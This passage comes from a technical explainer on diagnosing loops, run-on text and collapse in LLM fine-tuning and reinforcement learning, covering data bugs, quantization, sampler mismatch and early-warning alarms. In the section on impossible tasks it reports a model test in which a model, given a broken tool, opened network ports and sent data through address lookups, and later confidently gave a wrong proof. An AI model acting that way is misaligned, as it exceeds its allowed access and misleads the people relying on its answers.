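If p is 0.2 and x is 0.05, the token appears at that position in about 82% of such texts instead of 20%. Fine-tuning then makes the token more likely, and the same draws favour it again in the next round. By the third round, a single phrase appeared in nearly every text from the fastest-changing models. When the researchers later gave each text its own seed, 46% of StableLM's texts still began with that phrase. Repetition across texts can therefore come from a seed setting, without any contradictory data or reward hack.

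Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three rounds. Their diversity scores stayed high, probably because gibberish seldom repeats a phrase, but perplexity measured with a different model revealed the problem. Evidently, either the quality filter had let through enough poor text to cause this, or the models had lost coherence in a way that selecting among their own texts couldn't repair.

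*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) followed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through six generations of fine-tuning on its own writing. In each generation the model wrote 80 long documents on 40 topics, and the next model trained on 40 of them. Individual documents grew more repetitive. By the sixth generation, a document about the kindness of strangers alternated between two nearly identical paragraphs until it reached the length limit. One about water filters became vague, repeating a general phrase three times in its first 200 words and leaving out the technical details of the original.

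Mitchell tracked this with a measure called the text entropy rate, which needs only the text. For each word position i, a program finds the length Lᵢ of the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't occurred earlier in the document. For a text of n words,

entropy rate = n · log₂ n ÷ (L₁ + … + Lₙ)

Repetitive text has long matches and therefore a low rate. The study used the first 1,500 words of each document, for which the formula reduces to 10.55 divided by the average L. The original version of the kindness document scored 4.72 bits per word, so a phrase became new after about two words. The looping version scored 0.08, so a phrase became new after about 130 words. The average for the sixth generation was 0.79.

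The usual alternative is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which requires access to its log probabilities. Across the generations, the two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.454 within topics, with a positive correlation for 30 of 39 topics. This correlation is moderate, and part of it may arise because both measures fell after training began. It shows that the two measures partly track each other during this kind of decline, but not that either can identify a cause. The correlation disappeared in a different setup, where a model repeatedly rephrased existing documents.

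The text measure was more useful for choosing training data. Keeping the documents with the highest text entropy rate raised the sixth-generation average from 0.79 to 1.43 and reduced repeated four-word phrases by 19%. Selecting by the model's own entropy had no significant effect on repetition, because nearly all documents scored about the same after one round of training. Selecting the documents with the smallest share of repeated four-word phrases also brought no benefit. Even the best filter only slowed the decline, since the documents it chose at the start had averaged 3.98.

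Mitchell cut every training document at the point where four-word phrases began to repeat, so the training data contained very little of the repetition that later appeared. A model that fitted this data perfectly should rarely have looped. The prompts asked for at least 3,000 words and told the model not to stop early, which may have encouraged padding. But every condition used the same prompts, and repetition still grew over the generations. The setup didn't reward a hack or set one target against another, so growing repetition during self-training is weak evidence of either.

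### What happens when the filter contains conflicting rewards

Filtering with two conflicting rewards should produce a mixture of answers, much as contradictory SFT labels do. Suppose a developer selects each training answer with one of two reward functions, using the first with probability q. If the first accepts only long answers and the second only short ones, a fraction q of the kept answers is long after every round. Loops disappear unless one of the rewards accepts them.

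Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. If the two rewards favour sufficiently different answers, and all other answers become less common in every round, the model keeps both favoured kinds in proportions close to q and 1 − q. Their image experiment suggests that this balance can be fragile. With q at 0.5, the image classes remained fairly varied, with an entropy of 1.10. With q at 0.3, almost all the images belonged to one class. The entropy was 0.04, about the same as with a single reward, whereas a 30–70 split between two classes would give 0.61.

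People's preferences may also shift as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that when this happens, training only on user-selected outputs amplifies whatever had an early advantage until it dominates. Adding enough reference data in each round leads to a single stable outcome instead.

For text, Falahati and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 with two target lengths. The reward was minus the difference between an answer's word count and the target. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths remained, so the model didn't settle on one compromise length. That fits the theory, but varied lengths are little evidence of readability. The reward depends only on word count, so a model could reach the longer target by repeating a sentence and the shorter one by stopping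 mid-thought.

There appears to be no controlled experiment that adds conflicting rewards to the filter and counts degenerate outputs after each round. Such an experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with filters that keep equal numbers of answers. One filter would use a single reward, one would alternate between two compatible rewards, and one between two conflicting rewards. Another copy would train on randomly kept answers, because self-training alone can increase repetition. Each sampled answer would need its own random seed.

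The researchers would need to count loops, truncated answers and premature stops before filtering, since a good filter removes most of them. They would also need an independent check for hacks, such as hidden tests. If conflicting rewards break text by themselves, the copy trained on them should produce more degenerate answers than the other three. There is no reason to expect this from the filtering rule as long as both rewards reject broken text.

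## What else produces the same symptoms?

A model can loop, run on or stop short for reasons unrelated to conflicting signals. A bug in the code that prepares the training examples can keep it from learning to stop, and compressing its weights too far can make it loop even if it was trained well. Most of these causes are much faster to check than a whole dataset, so an engineer should usually rule them out first.

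### End tokens that never reach the loss

SFT code processes examples in batches, pads the shorter ones to a common length, and leaves the padding tokens out of the loss. Many developers reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding, and the code may then leave out every copy of it, including the one that ends the answer. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, advise against reusing the token because the resulting models often keep writing after finishing a summary. They used a separate padding token when they reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarisation, and their final model always ended its summaries.

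Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning library, includes a similar warning. *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, a bug report on the library by vwxyzjn, found that some models failed to stop because their training examples never received an end token.

Truncation can also remove the end-of-sequence token. If the training code cuts every example at 1,024 tokens, longer examples lose their endings. The model would then learn to end short answers but not long ones, and an engineer could easily mistake the endless long answers for trouble with hard problems.

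Contradictory targets about length can also produce answers that don't end, but they leave the end token with a substantial probability, such as the 0.4 in the earlier example of lists. If the end token was left out of the loss, training never raised its probability at the end of an answer and lowered it everywhere else. A quicker check is to take one batch just before the loss calculation and count the end tokens included in the loss. Single-turn examples should have one per answer.

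The opposite mistake makes a model stop too early. *BackPlay* (2026) describes this in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The usual training code pads every example to a fixed length with end tokens and counts them in the loss. If an example has 200 real tokens and the fixed length is 1,024, about 80% of it is end tokens, and the model learns to predict them too readily. Counting only the first 16 end tokens in the loss solved the problem. A left-to-right model should be less vulnerable, because it is trained to predict the extra end tokens only after a first one, and generation normally stops at the first.

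### Templates, stop rules and loss masks

A chat template is the fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. According to Sebastian Raschka, a missing marker at the start of the assistant's turn, or the wrong end-of-turn token, can make a model write both sides of a conversation indefinitely. The same symptom can occur when the model ends its turn correctly but the software is set to stop at a different token. To distinguish these cases, one can print the raw output with its special tokens visible. If the right token appears where the answer should end, the model has learned to stop and the fault is in the software.

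A bug in the generation code can also cause a loop by itself. If the code feeds the model the original prompt at every step without adding the newest token, the model makes the same prediction each time, and greedy decoding repeats one token forever. Raschka recommends starting with greedy decoding and the correct template, and logging the token numbers to confirm that each step adds exactly one token.

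He then compares greedy decoding with moderate sampling. If sampling usually stops the loop, the decoding settings are probably part of the problem. If the model loops on many prompts at every setting, he suspects the model, the data or the template. But the data may still be at fault even when sampling stops the loop. The graph network that Pipis and colleagues trained on conflicting walks looped badly only under greedy decoding.

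The loss mask determines which tokens the model learns to predict. *MedGemma finetuning*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, explains that Hugging Face's SFT trainer includes both the prompt and the answer in the loss by default. This is standard and often harmless, but if the prompt takes up 900 of an example's 1,000 tokens, 90% of the predictions that count are for text the model should never have to write. In conversations with several turns, the model also learns to write the user's next message, which it may do if it fails to stop. A mask that is off by a few tokens could also leave out the end token. To check, an engineer can print only the tokens that count towards the loss, which should normally be the answer followed by its end token.

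An engineer can test for all of these faults at once by keeping the code and replacing the dataset with a hundred short, consistent examples. If the model still continues past the end of its answer or writes the user's turns, contradictions in the original data can't be the whole explanation.

### Too many epochs or too high a learning rate

Each training pass over the same answers raises the probability that a model assigns to their exact wording. Duplicates add to this effect, since a record that appears five times in the data gets 15 exposures in three epochs. Raschka's list of causes of repetition includes duplicated records and synthetic answers that share the same headings or transitions. A learning rate that is too high instead makes each update overshoot. This can damage weights that the model uses for everything, so the likely result is gibberish on all kinds of prompts.

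The training loss helps to distinguish overfitting from contradictory labels. In overfitting, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises, whereas contradictory labels stop the training loss from falling below a certain level, however long training lasts. The distinction is less clear when the prompts with contradictory labels differ slightly, because the model can memorise the label for each one.

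The simplest test for the learning rate is a short second run on the same data at a third of the rate. If the gibberish disappears, the data alone didn't cause it. Contradictory labels may still have contributed, since a high learning rate amplifies their effect.

### Words that start loops

Liquid AI offers another explanation in its account of Antidoom, a method of training against the token that starts a loop. Some words become too likely during training, perhaps because they are unusually common in synthetic data. When no continuation is clearly most likely, the model produces one of these words and restarts the same line of reasoning.

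"Wait" is the best-known example, but it wasn't the most common. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, these tokens started the most loops:

| First token of the loop | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| the | 11.4% |
| So | 4.5% |
| Alternatively | 3.2% |
| Wait | 2.6% |
| But | 2.5% |

The company doesn't report how often each word appears in the model's normal output, so these shares have no baseline. "The" is among the most frequent words in English, so it would start many loops even if loops began at random. If "the" made up 5% of normal output and "Wait" made up 0.2%, "the" would be about twice as common at the start of loops as in normal output, and "Wait" about 13 times as common. The table therefore shows which words start loops, but not which words the model has been overtrained on.

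Liquid AI builds the training data by running the model at low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops and finding the first token of the first repeat. At that position, it collects up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions. Training then raises the probability of the alternatives and lowers that of the token that started the loop. The developers limit how often the most common loop-starting tokens appear in the data, because suppressing them too strongly harms the model's reasoning. Collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs.

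Under greedy decoding, the method cut the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1%, and the model's benchmark scores rose markedly. The company tested the method on varied prompts that require a lot of reasoning. Both models in its published results are small, so it isn't clear how well the method works on larger ones.

The training examples contain no new mathematics or code, so Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the model looping less often and reaching answers it could already produce. If so, many of these loops weren't caused by a step the model couldn't take. The result is weaker evidence that overtrained words cause loops, because teaching the model alternatives to the token that starts a loop could work regardless of why that token was likely.

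Liquid AI usually stops training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of examples. Training to that point typically lowered loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. New loops often appeared after longer training, which is some evidence that too much training can itself cause loops.

An engineer can test whether word choice caused the loop in a single answer by replacing the loop's first token with a likely alternative and letting the model continue. If this often leads to a correct solution, the word choice was probably the main obstacle. If the model soon loops again, a hard step or contradictory data is a more plausible cause.

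### Compression after training

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed the weights of two Qwen3 models from 16 bits to 2 and compared the models' answers on nine benchmarks before and after. The fine-tuning was the same in both versions, so it can't explain any difference.

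| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 2 bits | 2-bit answers that finished their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Easy | 94.8% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

Accuracy generally fell most where loops increased most, with a correlation of −0.85. But on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the larger model lost 11 points while almost always finishing its reasoning, so an absence of loops doesn't prove that compression was harmless. Some loops began before the model had found any answer, and others after it had given one.

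The researchers also used loops to decide when to intervene. If the model had given an answer before the loop, the software returned it. Otherwise, the software reran the problem at 16 bits. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%.

The number of bits alone doesn't determine the damage. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), going from 4 bits to 2 added no loops on 120 problems. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks, and the paper traces its loops to removing 192 of these experts from every layer. In *STEPQuant* (2026), even 4 bits were too few for uniform quantization of the running memory that a Kimi model keeps as it reads and writes. The model's answers to AIME problems averaged 63,400 tokens, close to the limit of 65,536, and almost none were correct.

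Compression can also be blamed for loops it didn't cause. In *Qwen3.5-9B — anti-repetition-loop QLoRA*, jiguack had attributed the model's loops to a compressed cache of earlier tokens, but the loop rate on the same prompts was 48.4% both with and without compression. Running the same prompts without compression is therefore the right test, provided the length limit is high enough for loops to develop.

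### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to generate the rollouts and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training then reinforces or discourages tokens that the first program sampled with different probabilities from the ones the second program calculates.

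*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With an ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched sampler, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME reward reached 0.534. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it can cause a collapse without any contradictory reward.

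The usual KL measurements don't always reveal the problem. In one run with a smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimated KL between successive versions of the model stayed close to its value in a stable run.

These experiments measured rewards, and there is less evidence about the resulting text. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token often triggers the collapse of a whole answer. The sampler may give that token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while the average difference for the other tokens is about 0.001. Such tokens became more common as entropy rose sharply, which suggests that the collapsed text is more likely to be gibberish than a repeating loop. One difference of 0.39 in an answer of 1,000 tokens raises the average only from 0.001 to about 0.0014, so an engineer should look at the largest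 difference instead.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why mixture-of-experts models suffer more. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes all the later calculations. They also derive how the size of the disagreement affects the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's:

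ratio = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

Here p is the trainer's probability for a token and ε is the trainer's log odds minus the sampler's. If ε is 1, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 1.86 when p is 0.5 but only 1.02 when p is 0.99. A check based on the ratio could therefore miss a large disagreement about a high-probability token.

The trainer can test for a mismatch by recalculating the probabilities of a batch of rollouts before it updates the weights. Faster sampling software is especially suspect. When outputs change after a speed-up, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends comparing them with rollouts at ordinary precision and checking whether tokens now go to different experts. A model trained only with SFT on fixed answers can't have this fault, because its training used no sampler.

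### Impossible tasks and broken tools

A model can also get stuck because the task has no solution. In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview a simple question that required a command-line tool, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts. After the first dozen commands failed, it tried stranger workarounds, such as writing its results into file names, opening network ports and sending data through internet address lookups. Towards the end, it repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

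In another task, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved as stated. It quickly identified the problem as underspecified but still tried to prove it. It then set the free variables to zero, which makes the inequality trivial, and went over this version 56 times before confidently giving a wrong proof.

Neither case requires contradictory training. The tool gave the model nothing to work with in the first case, and no correct proof existed in the second. During reinforcement learning, every honest attempt at such a task earns the same low score, so only a hack could score higher. A quick check is to run a command with a known result through the tool, or to have a person confirm that the problem has a solution.

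Other tasks have an answer that the model doesn't know. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 models loop when asked for long factual lists, such as all 88 constellations or the 151 original Pokémon. Loop rates reached 95%, and the loops persisted across rewordings, different software and most sampling settings. A developer who fine-tuned one of these models and then tested it on such lists could easily blame the new data. Running the same prompts on the original model would show that the loops were already there.

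### Models that swear when stuck

Swearing is a possible but uncertain sign that a model is stuck. *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, searched the reasoning and messages of 102 models in 200,353 agent runs. Fourteen of the models swore. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs. It swore in 133 of 198 attempts at ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its executable file and a description.

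Runs in which the model swears succeed 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). But swearing is concentrated in long, hard tasks, which probably explains part of the difference.

An earlier post, Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), shows how limited the signal is. The model used the strongest swear word in 50 of 2,655 runs, and 46 of the 48 that were graded failed. But about 75% of all its graded runs failed, and 96% of the failures contained no swearing. Using swearing to detect failures would therefore be right 96% of the time but would catch only about 4% of them.

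Counting words would also be misleading, because 241 of the 316 uses came from two runaway runs. In one, the model was trying to find an asteroid's orbit and wrote a single reply of more than 500,000 characters that repeated the same few sentences. It kept looping for another 37 steps, until it filled its context window.

Nothing in these results connects swearing with contradictory training data. Connor Frank, who wrote both posts, suspects that companies now train models on harder tasks, where the models reach more dead ends. Ember-1, a version of Kimi K3 trained to use about 40% fewer reasoning tokens, swore in 1.8% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Kimi K3. A conflict between brevity and correctness could have contributed to the difference, but so could a different mix of tasks.

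### Causes and checks

Comparisons between causes are valid only if the model size, prompts, temperature and length limit stay the same, because each can change the rate of broken text. Some of the table's entries on decoding and prompts are inferred from the mechanisms and still need direct tests.

| Cause | Typical symptom | Survives a change of decoding settings? | Clusters on certain prompts? | Quickest check |
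|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory SFT targets | Inconsistent answers, sometimes loops | Loops often disappear with sampling; inconsistency appears | Yes, where targets disagree | Sample one prompt repeatedly and compare its labels |
| End token missing from the loss or examples | A good answer that runs on | Yes | Usually no; long answers if truncation removed the token | Count the end tokens in the loss |
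| Wrong chat template or stop rule | The model writes both sides of a conversation | Yes | No | Print the raw output with special tokens |
| Loss mask over the wrong tokens | Invented user messages or repeated prompts | Usually | Mostly in conversations with several turns | Print the tokens that count towards the loss |
| Too many epochs | Memorised phrases, loops | Partly | Yes, near the training examples | Compare training loss with held-out loss |
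| Learning rate too high | Gibberish | Yes | No | Repeat a short run at a third of the rate |
| Overtrained words | Loops that start with words such as "So" or "Wait" | Partly; less common at high temperature | Yes, hard maths and code | Replace the first token of the loop |
| Quantization or removed experts | Loops, unfinished reasoning | Often | Yes, mostly harder tasks | Run the same prompts on the uncompressed model |
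| Mismatch between sampler and trainer | Falling reward and rising entropy during reinforcement learning | Yes, once training has damaged the weights | Probably not | Compare both programs' probabilities for the same tokens |
| Impossible task or broken tool | Endless attempts, circular reasoning | Yes | Yes, strongly | Test the tool, or confirm that a solution exists |
| Missing knowledge | Lists that repeat one entry | Usually | Yes, long factual lists | Run the same prompts on the model before fine-tuning |

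## How early and how reliably do these symptoms warn of a failing run?

A symptom is a useful warning only if it appears before quality falls and rarely appears in healthy runs. Training curves often don't establish either condition. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the student models began to loop at nearly the same training step as their accuracy on test problems fell, so the loops confirmed the failure but gave almost no warning. A paper that plots only collapsed runs can't show how often the same symptom appears in runs that turn out well.

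The best evidence comes from fixing an alarm rule in advance and testing it on runs that were not used to design it. Such tests are rare, and the results aren't always encouraging. For example, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that, within single answers, untrained repetition and entropy rules warned of a coming loop little more often than random alarms.

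### An alarm tested on new runs

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested an alarm for whole training runs. The runs trained Qwen3 models as agents, mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A successful attempt earned 10 points and a failed one earned none. Since success is rare early in training, Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next, such as its location. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the extra reward was

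step reward = 0.1 · (current prediction score − previous prediction score)

Over a whole attempt, these differences add up to the last score minus the first, times 0.1. The total can't exceed 0.1, which looks harmless next to the 10 points for success.

The prediction reward was dangerous because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, the only remaining reward differences come from the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. The division scales these differences up to normal size, as it did with tiny differences in length under the length penalty, so shrinking the prediction reward doesn't weaken its effect. In such groups, Wang measured advantages as large as 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

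The models learned to make their surroundings predictable. A collapsed model with 1.7 billion parameters repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one, and visited 1.25 locations per attempt instead of 4.6. Its predictions were perfect, but it never completed a task. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model, so it would have scored better on a check for malformed output. Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. A 4-billion-parameter model then finished with 52% success, close to the 50% it reached without any prediction reward.

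Wang's alarm fires once a run has met three conditions, which don't have to occur at the same time:

- Entropy has declined.
- The prediction score has reached at least 0.95.
- Attempts have reached at least 95% of the maximum length, or 47.5 of 50 steps in ALFWorld.

Wang chose the alarm's thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze the rule, and applied it once to fourteen other runs. Three of these had collapsed under the prediction reward, and the alarm fired before the collapse in all three. Wang dated each collapse from the first check in a lasting period with success at or below 6.5%. The alarm fired 73 steps earlier in a run with groups of 8 attempts instead of 4, 53 steps earlier in one with a tenth of the prediction reward, and 13 steps earlier in one with groups of 16. The runs were 150 steps long.

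Thirteen steps of warning may be too few to save a model by changing its training. Nothing Wang tried restored a collapsed model, and gradually removing the prediction reward worked only when the removal was complete before success began to decline. In the original run with 4 billion parameters, the decline began around step 45 and success reached zero at step 85. If the run with groups of 16 followed a similar course, its alarm came well after the decline had begun. Stopping the run at that point could still have saved the compute for the remaining steps.

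The alarm fired in one of the other eleven runs, all of which were healthy by the measurements made during training. That run rewarded the model for reporting confidence and never collapsed, but a larger evaluation later measured its success rate at 38.6%, compared with an average of 44.1% for ordinary training. The alarm may have been false, or it may have detected a milder problem that the smaller evaluation missed.

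### What fourteen runs can show

The rule caught all three collapses, a detection rate of 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%. A rule that caught only 29% of collapses would still catch three in a row about once in 40 tries. One false alarm in eleven healthy runs is a rate of 9%, with an interval from 0.2% to 41%. Two of those eleven runs had helped motivate the rule, and excluding them raises the upper limit to 48%.

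The intervals account only for chance variation and hold only if future runs resemble the tested ones, which were close variants of a run used to set the thresholds. At least five more runs collapsed after the evaluation date, including two in a simulated online shop, but Wang never scored them against the rule. If the rule had caught five more collapses, the lower limit on detection would have risen to 63%. A rule would have to catch 36 out of 36 collapses to raise that limit to 90%.

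Two other runs, with an 8-billion-parameter model, collapsed for a different reason. In both, the model was trained to predict observations through an additional loss instead of a reward. In the one Wang examined closely, attempts didn't grow to the maximum length, and the text the model wrote at each step shrank from 179 tokens to 36. Wang's rule doesn't cover this kind of failure. It also needs a prediction score, which most training runs don't have, so its results provide little evidence about an alarm based on entropy and length alone.

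### Why entropy falls in some collapses and rises in others

Entropy often falls because the model has learned what to do, so it would have been a poor warning sign by itself in these experiments. It fell to 0.095 in a run that was improving, and to 0.04 in another just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. *ECHO* (2026), which trains agents to narrow down a set of candidates by asking questions, reports a similar case. Its agents finished with lower entropy than agents trained with ordinary GRPO (0.171 compared with 0.663) but solved more of their tasks (66% compared with 17%).

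A fall becomes harmful when the model stops trying alternatives too soon. In the first version of a search agent that Verma trained, entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts became alike, and learning stalled. If the reward is 1 or 0, a group has g answers and each succeeds with probability p, the expected variance of the group's rewards is

p · (1 − p) · (g − 1)/g

With pass/fail rewards, the expected reward variance within a group of eight samples is 0.22 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.017 when it succeeds 2% or 98% of the time. Once a model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, it learns little from that prompt, even if the answer is wrong.

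*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that entropy fell during reinforcement learning from every SFT checkpoint, and more severely after longer SFT. Entropy before reinforcement learning was an imperfect predictor, because individual runs after 3.8 epochs of SFT departed from the expected order. The paper therefore recommends also tracking how fast entropy falls early in reinforcement learning.

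YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*. They trained two 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and questions about tables and text, in four combinations. They dated a collapse to the step after which the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed there for at least 10. The collapses began between about step 160 and step 600, and entropy rose sharply at the onset of each.

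Their explanation starts with a single update to a model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewarding the likely token lowers entropy a little, while rewarding the unlikely one raises it by nine times as much. Penalties have the opposite effects. If both tokens always earned the same advantage, the effects would cancel on average, because the model samples the likely token nine times as often. If likely tokens are penalised more often than they are rewarded, entropy can keep growing until the model samples many poor tokens.

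YSS and colleagues tested this by estimating each update's effect on entropy and discarding the updates that would raise it most. All four combinations then stayed stable throughout training. When the researchers also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, all four collapsed earlier than with no filter. This is good evidence that rising entropy contributes to such a collapse. It is weaker evidence that a sharp rise can serve as a warning, because the researchers chose settings known to collapse and the rise came as the collapse began. The experiments also don't show how often entropy rises sharply in a healthy run.

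Falling and rising entropy are signs of different failures. When entropy falls too far, the model stops exploring and the reward usually stalls. The reward can fall abruptly if entropy rises too far, because the model samples unlikely tokens. YSS and colleagues treat the loss of entropy as a separate problem that their study doesn't address.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that common remedies for falling entropy can cause it to explode. Verma's next two versions of the search agent gave the model a bonus for high entropy, but a small bonus didn't stop the fall and a large one made the text incoherent. It also matters when entropy is measured. In Wang's collapsed runs, entropy fell before the collapse and rose again afterwards, to between 0.39 and 0.52, so someone who looked only at the end would have seen higher entropy instead of the drop that warned of the collapse.

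The text doesn't always show whether entropy is rising or falling. In the run that *Quantile Advantage Estimation* describes as an entropy explosion, varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" gave way to rigid templates built on "so" and "let" by steps 80 to 200. One would expect such repetition from low entropy, and gibberish from high entropy.

It helps to read entropy alongside the reward. *Long-MDR* (2026), a report on training research agents, diagnoses a collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. A run that becomes more decisive while its reward is still improving would therefore not count as a collapse. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), entropy instead surged in several agent tasks after the reward had levelled off. The reward then dropped abruptly for a small Llama model in the simulated shop.

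### How much warning is there?

Verma's handbook makes the strongest claim about lead times, that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs appear in entropy, the spread of rewards, the KL from the reference model, update size, and the share of outputs with format errors. According to the handbook, entropy is the most predictive, and its fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 is visible before the text degrades.

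Entropy may move first because it is measured at every token, while looping is judged once per answer. A batch of 100 answers with 1,000 tokens each gives 100,000 measurements of entropy but only 100 checks for loops. If the loop rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, about 60% of such batches would still contain no loops. A broad shift in the model's predictions could show up in the average entropy long before anyone noticed it in the text. But the handbook doesn't measure the two delays side by side, so its order of events is one practitioner's observation, not an experimental result.

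The evidence for the 30 to 100 steps is also limited because it comes from one author's runs on one or a few GPUs, with no count of how many healthy runs showed the same signs. The handbook's plot of entropy in five versions of the search agent joins logged points with interpolated curves, so it can't show exactly when entropy changed. Some of Verma's runs also weaken the case for entropy as a warning sign. In the fifth version, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy on simple questions improved, and the handbook describes low entropy in another set of runs as productive. The handbook recommends reading entropy together with validation results.

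A change in behaviour gave a shorter warning. In a series of failed runs with the search agent, about 15 training steps before the reward fell, the number of search steps per attempt jumped. Verma treats 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, but calls it a rule of thumb based on these runs. An agent could also cross that threshold because its questions have become harder.

Lead times also vary widely between tasks. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents trained over several turns, found that the spread of rewards and the entropy often became unstable before the reward fell. In a simple gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70 and the reward peaked around step 120, which gave about 50 steps of warning. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10.

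One warning signal can't easily replace another. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes agents whose answers became templates that depended little on the prompt, although nearly all were in a valid format. The variance of the agents' rewards had a correlation of 0.63 with task reward, but only −0.14 with entropy and 0.12 with answer length. Monitoring only format, entropy and length could miss this failure.

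### How many alarms are true?

If faults are rare, even a fairly good alarm will usually be wrong when it fires. Suppose 5% of runs have a fault, and the alarm catches 60% of faulty runs but also fires on 10% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it will fire on 30 faulty runs and 95 healthy ones, so only 24% of its alarms will be correct.

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds of a fault after an alarm = odds before × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

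Before any alarm, the odds that a run is faulty are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies those odds by six, giving 6 to 19. The absence of an alarm is fairly reassuring in this example, since only 20 of the 875 runs without one are faulty, but those 20 are 40% of all the faulty runs.

The false-alarm rate has to cover the whole run, because a rate for single checks makes an alarm look more reliable than it is. If a monitor checks a healthy run 30 times, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of healthy runs will trigger at least one. Real checks are seldom independent, because entropy at one step resembles entropy at the next, so the true figure would usually be between 1% and 26%.

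The largest test suggests that 60% detection with 10% false alarms is optimistic for a general-purpose monitor. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 100 failed training runs and 200 matched healthy ones. To tell them apart, they tried curve-fitting programs, decision trees trained on statistics of the curves, and language models that read the curves along with the configuration, description and code. With false alarms allowed on 20% of healthy runs, the decision trees caught 41% of failures and the language models 36%. A simple KL threshold caught more, but the researchers had used the same criterion to label 38 of the 100 failures, so part of its success was guaranteed.

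The warnings also came late. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 10% away, they did so 61% to 67% of the time. These monitors read logged numbers, so it's unclear from the study whether counts of loops or truncated answers would have helped.

| Share of runs with a fault | True alarms, 60% detection and 10% false alarms | True alarms, 41% detection and 20% false alarms |
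|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 5% | 24% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% |

The results of Wang's test are compatible with almost any share of alarms being true. If 5% of runs are faulty, a 29% detection rate and a 41% false alarm rate would make 4% of alarms true, while a 100% detection rate and a 0.2% false alarm rate would make 96% true. An alarm is much more useful on a run that is already suspect, for instance because it uses a new reward, than on a routine one.

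### From a warning to a cause

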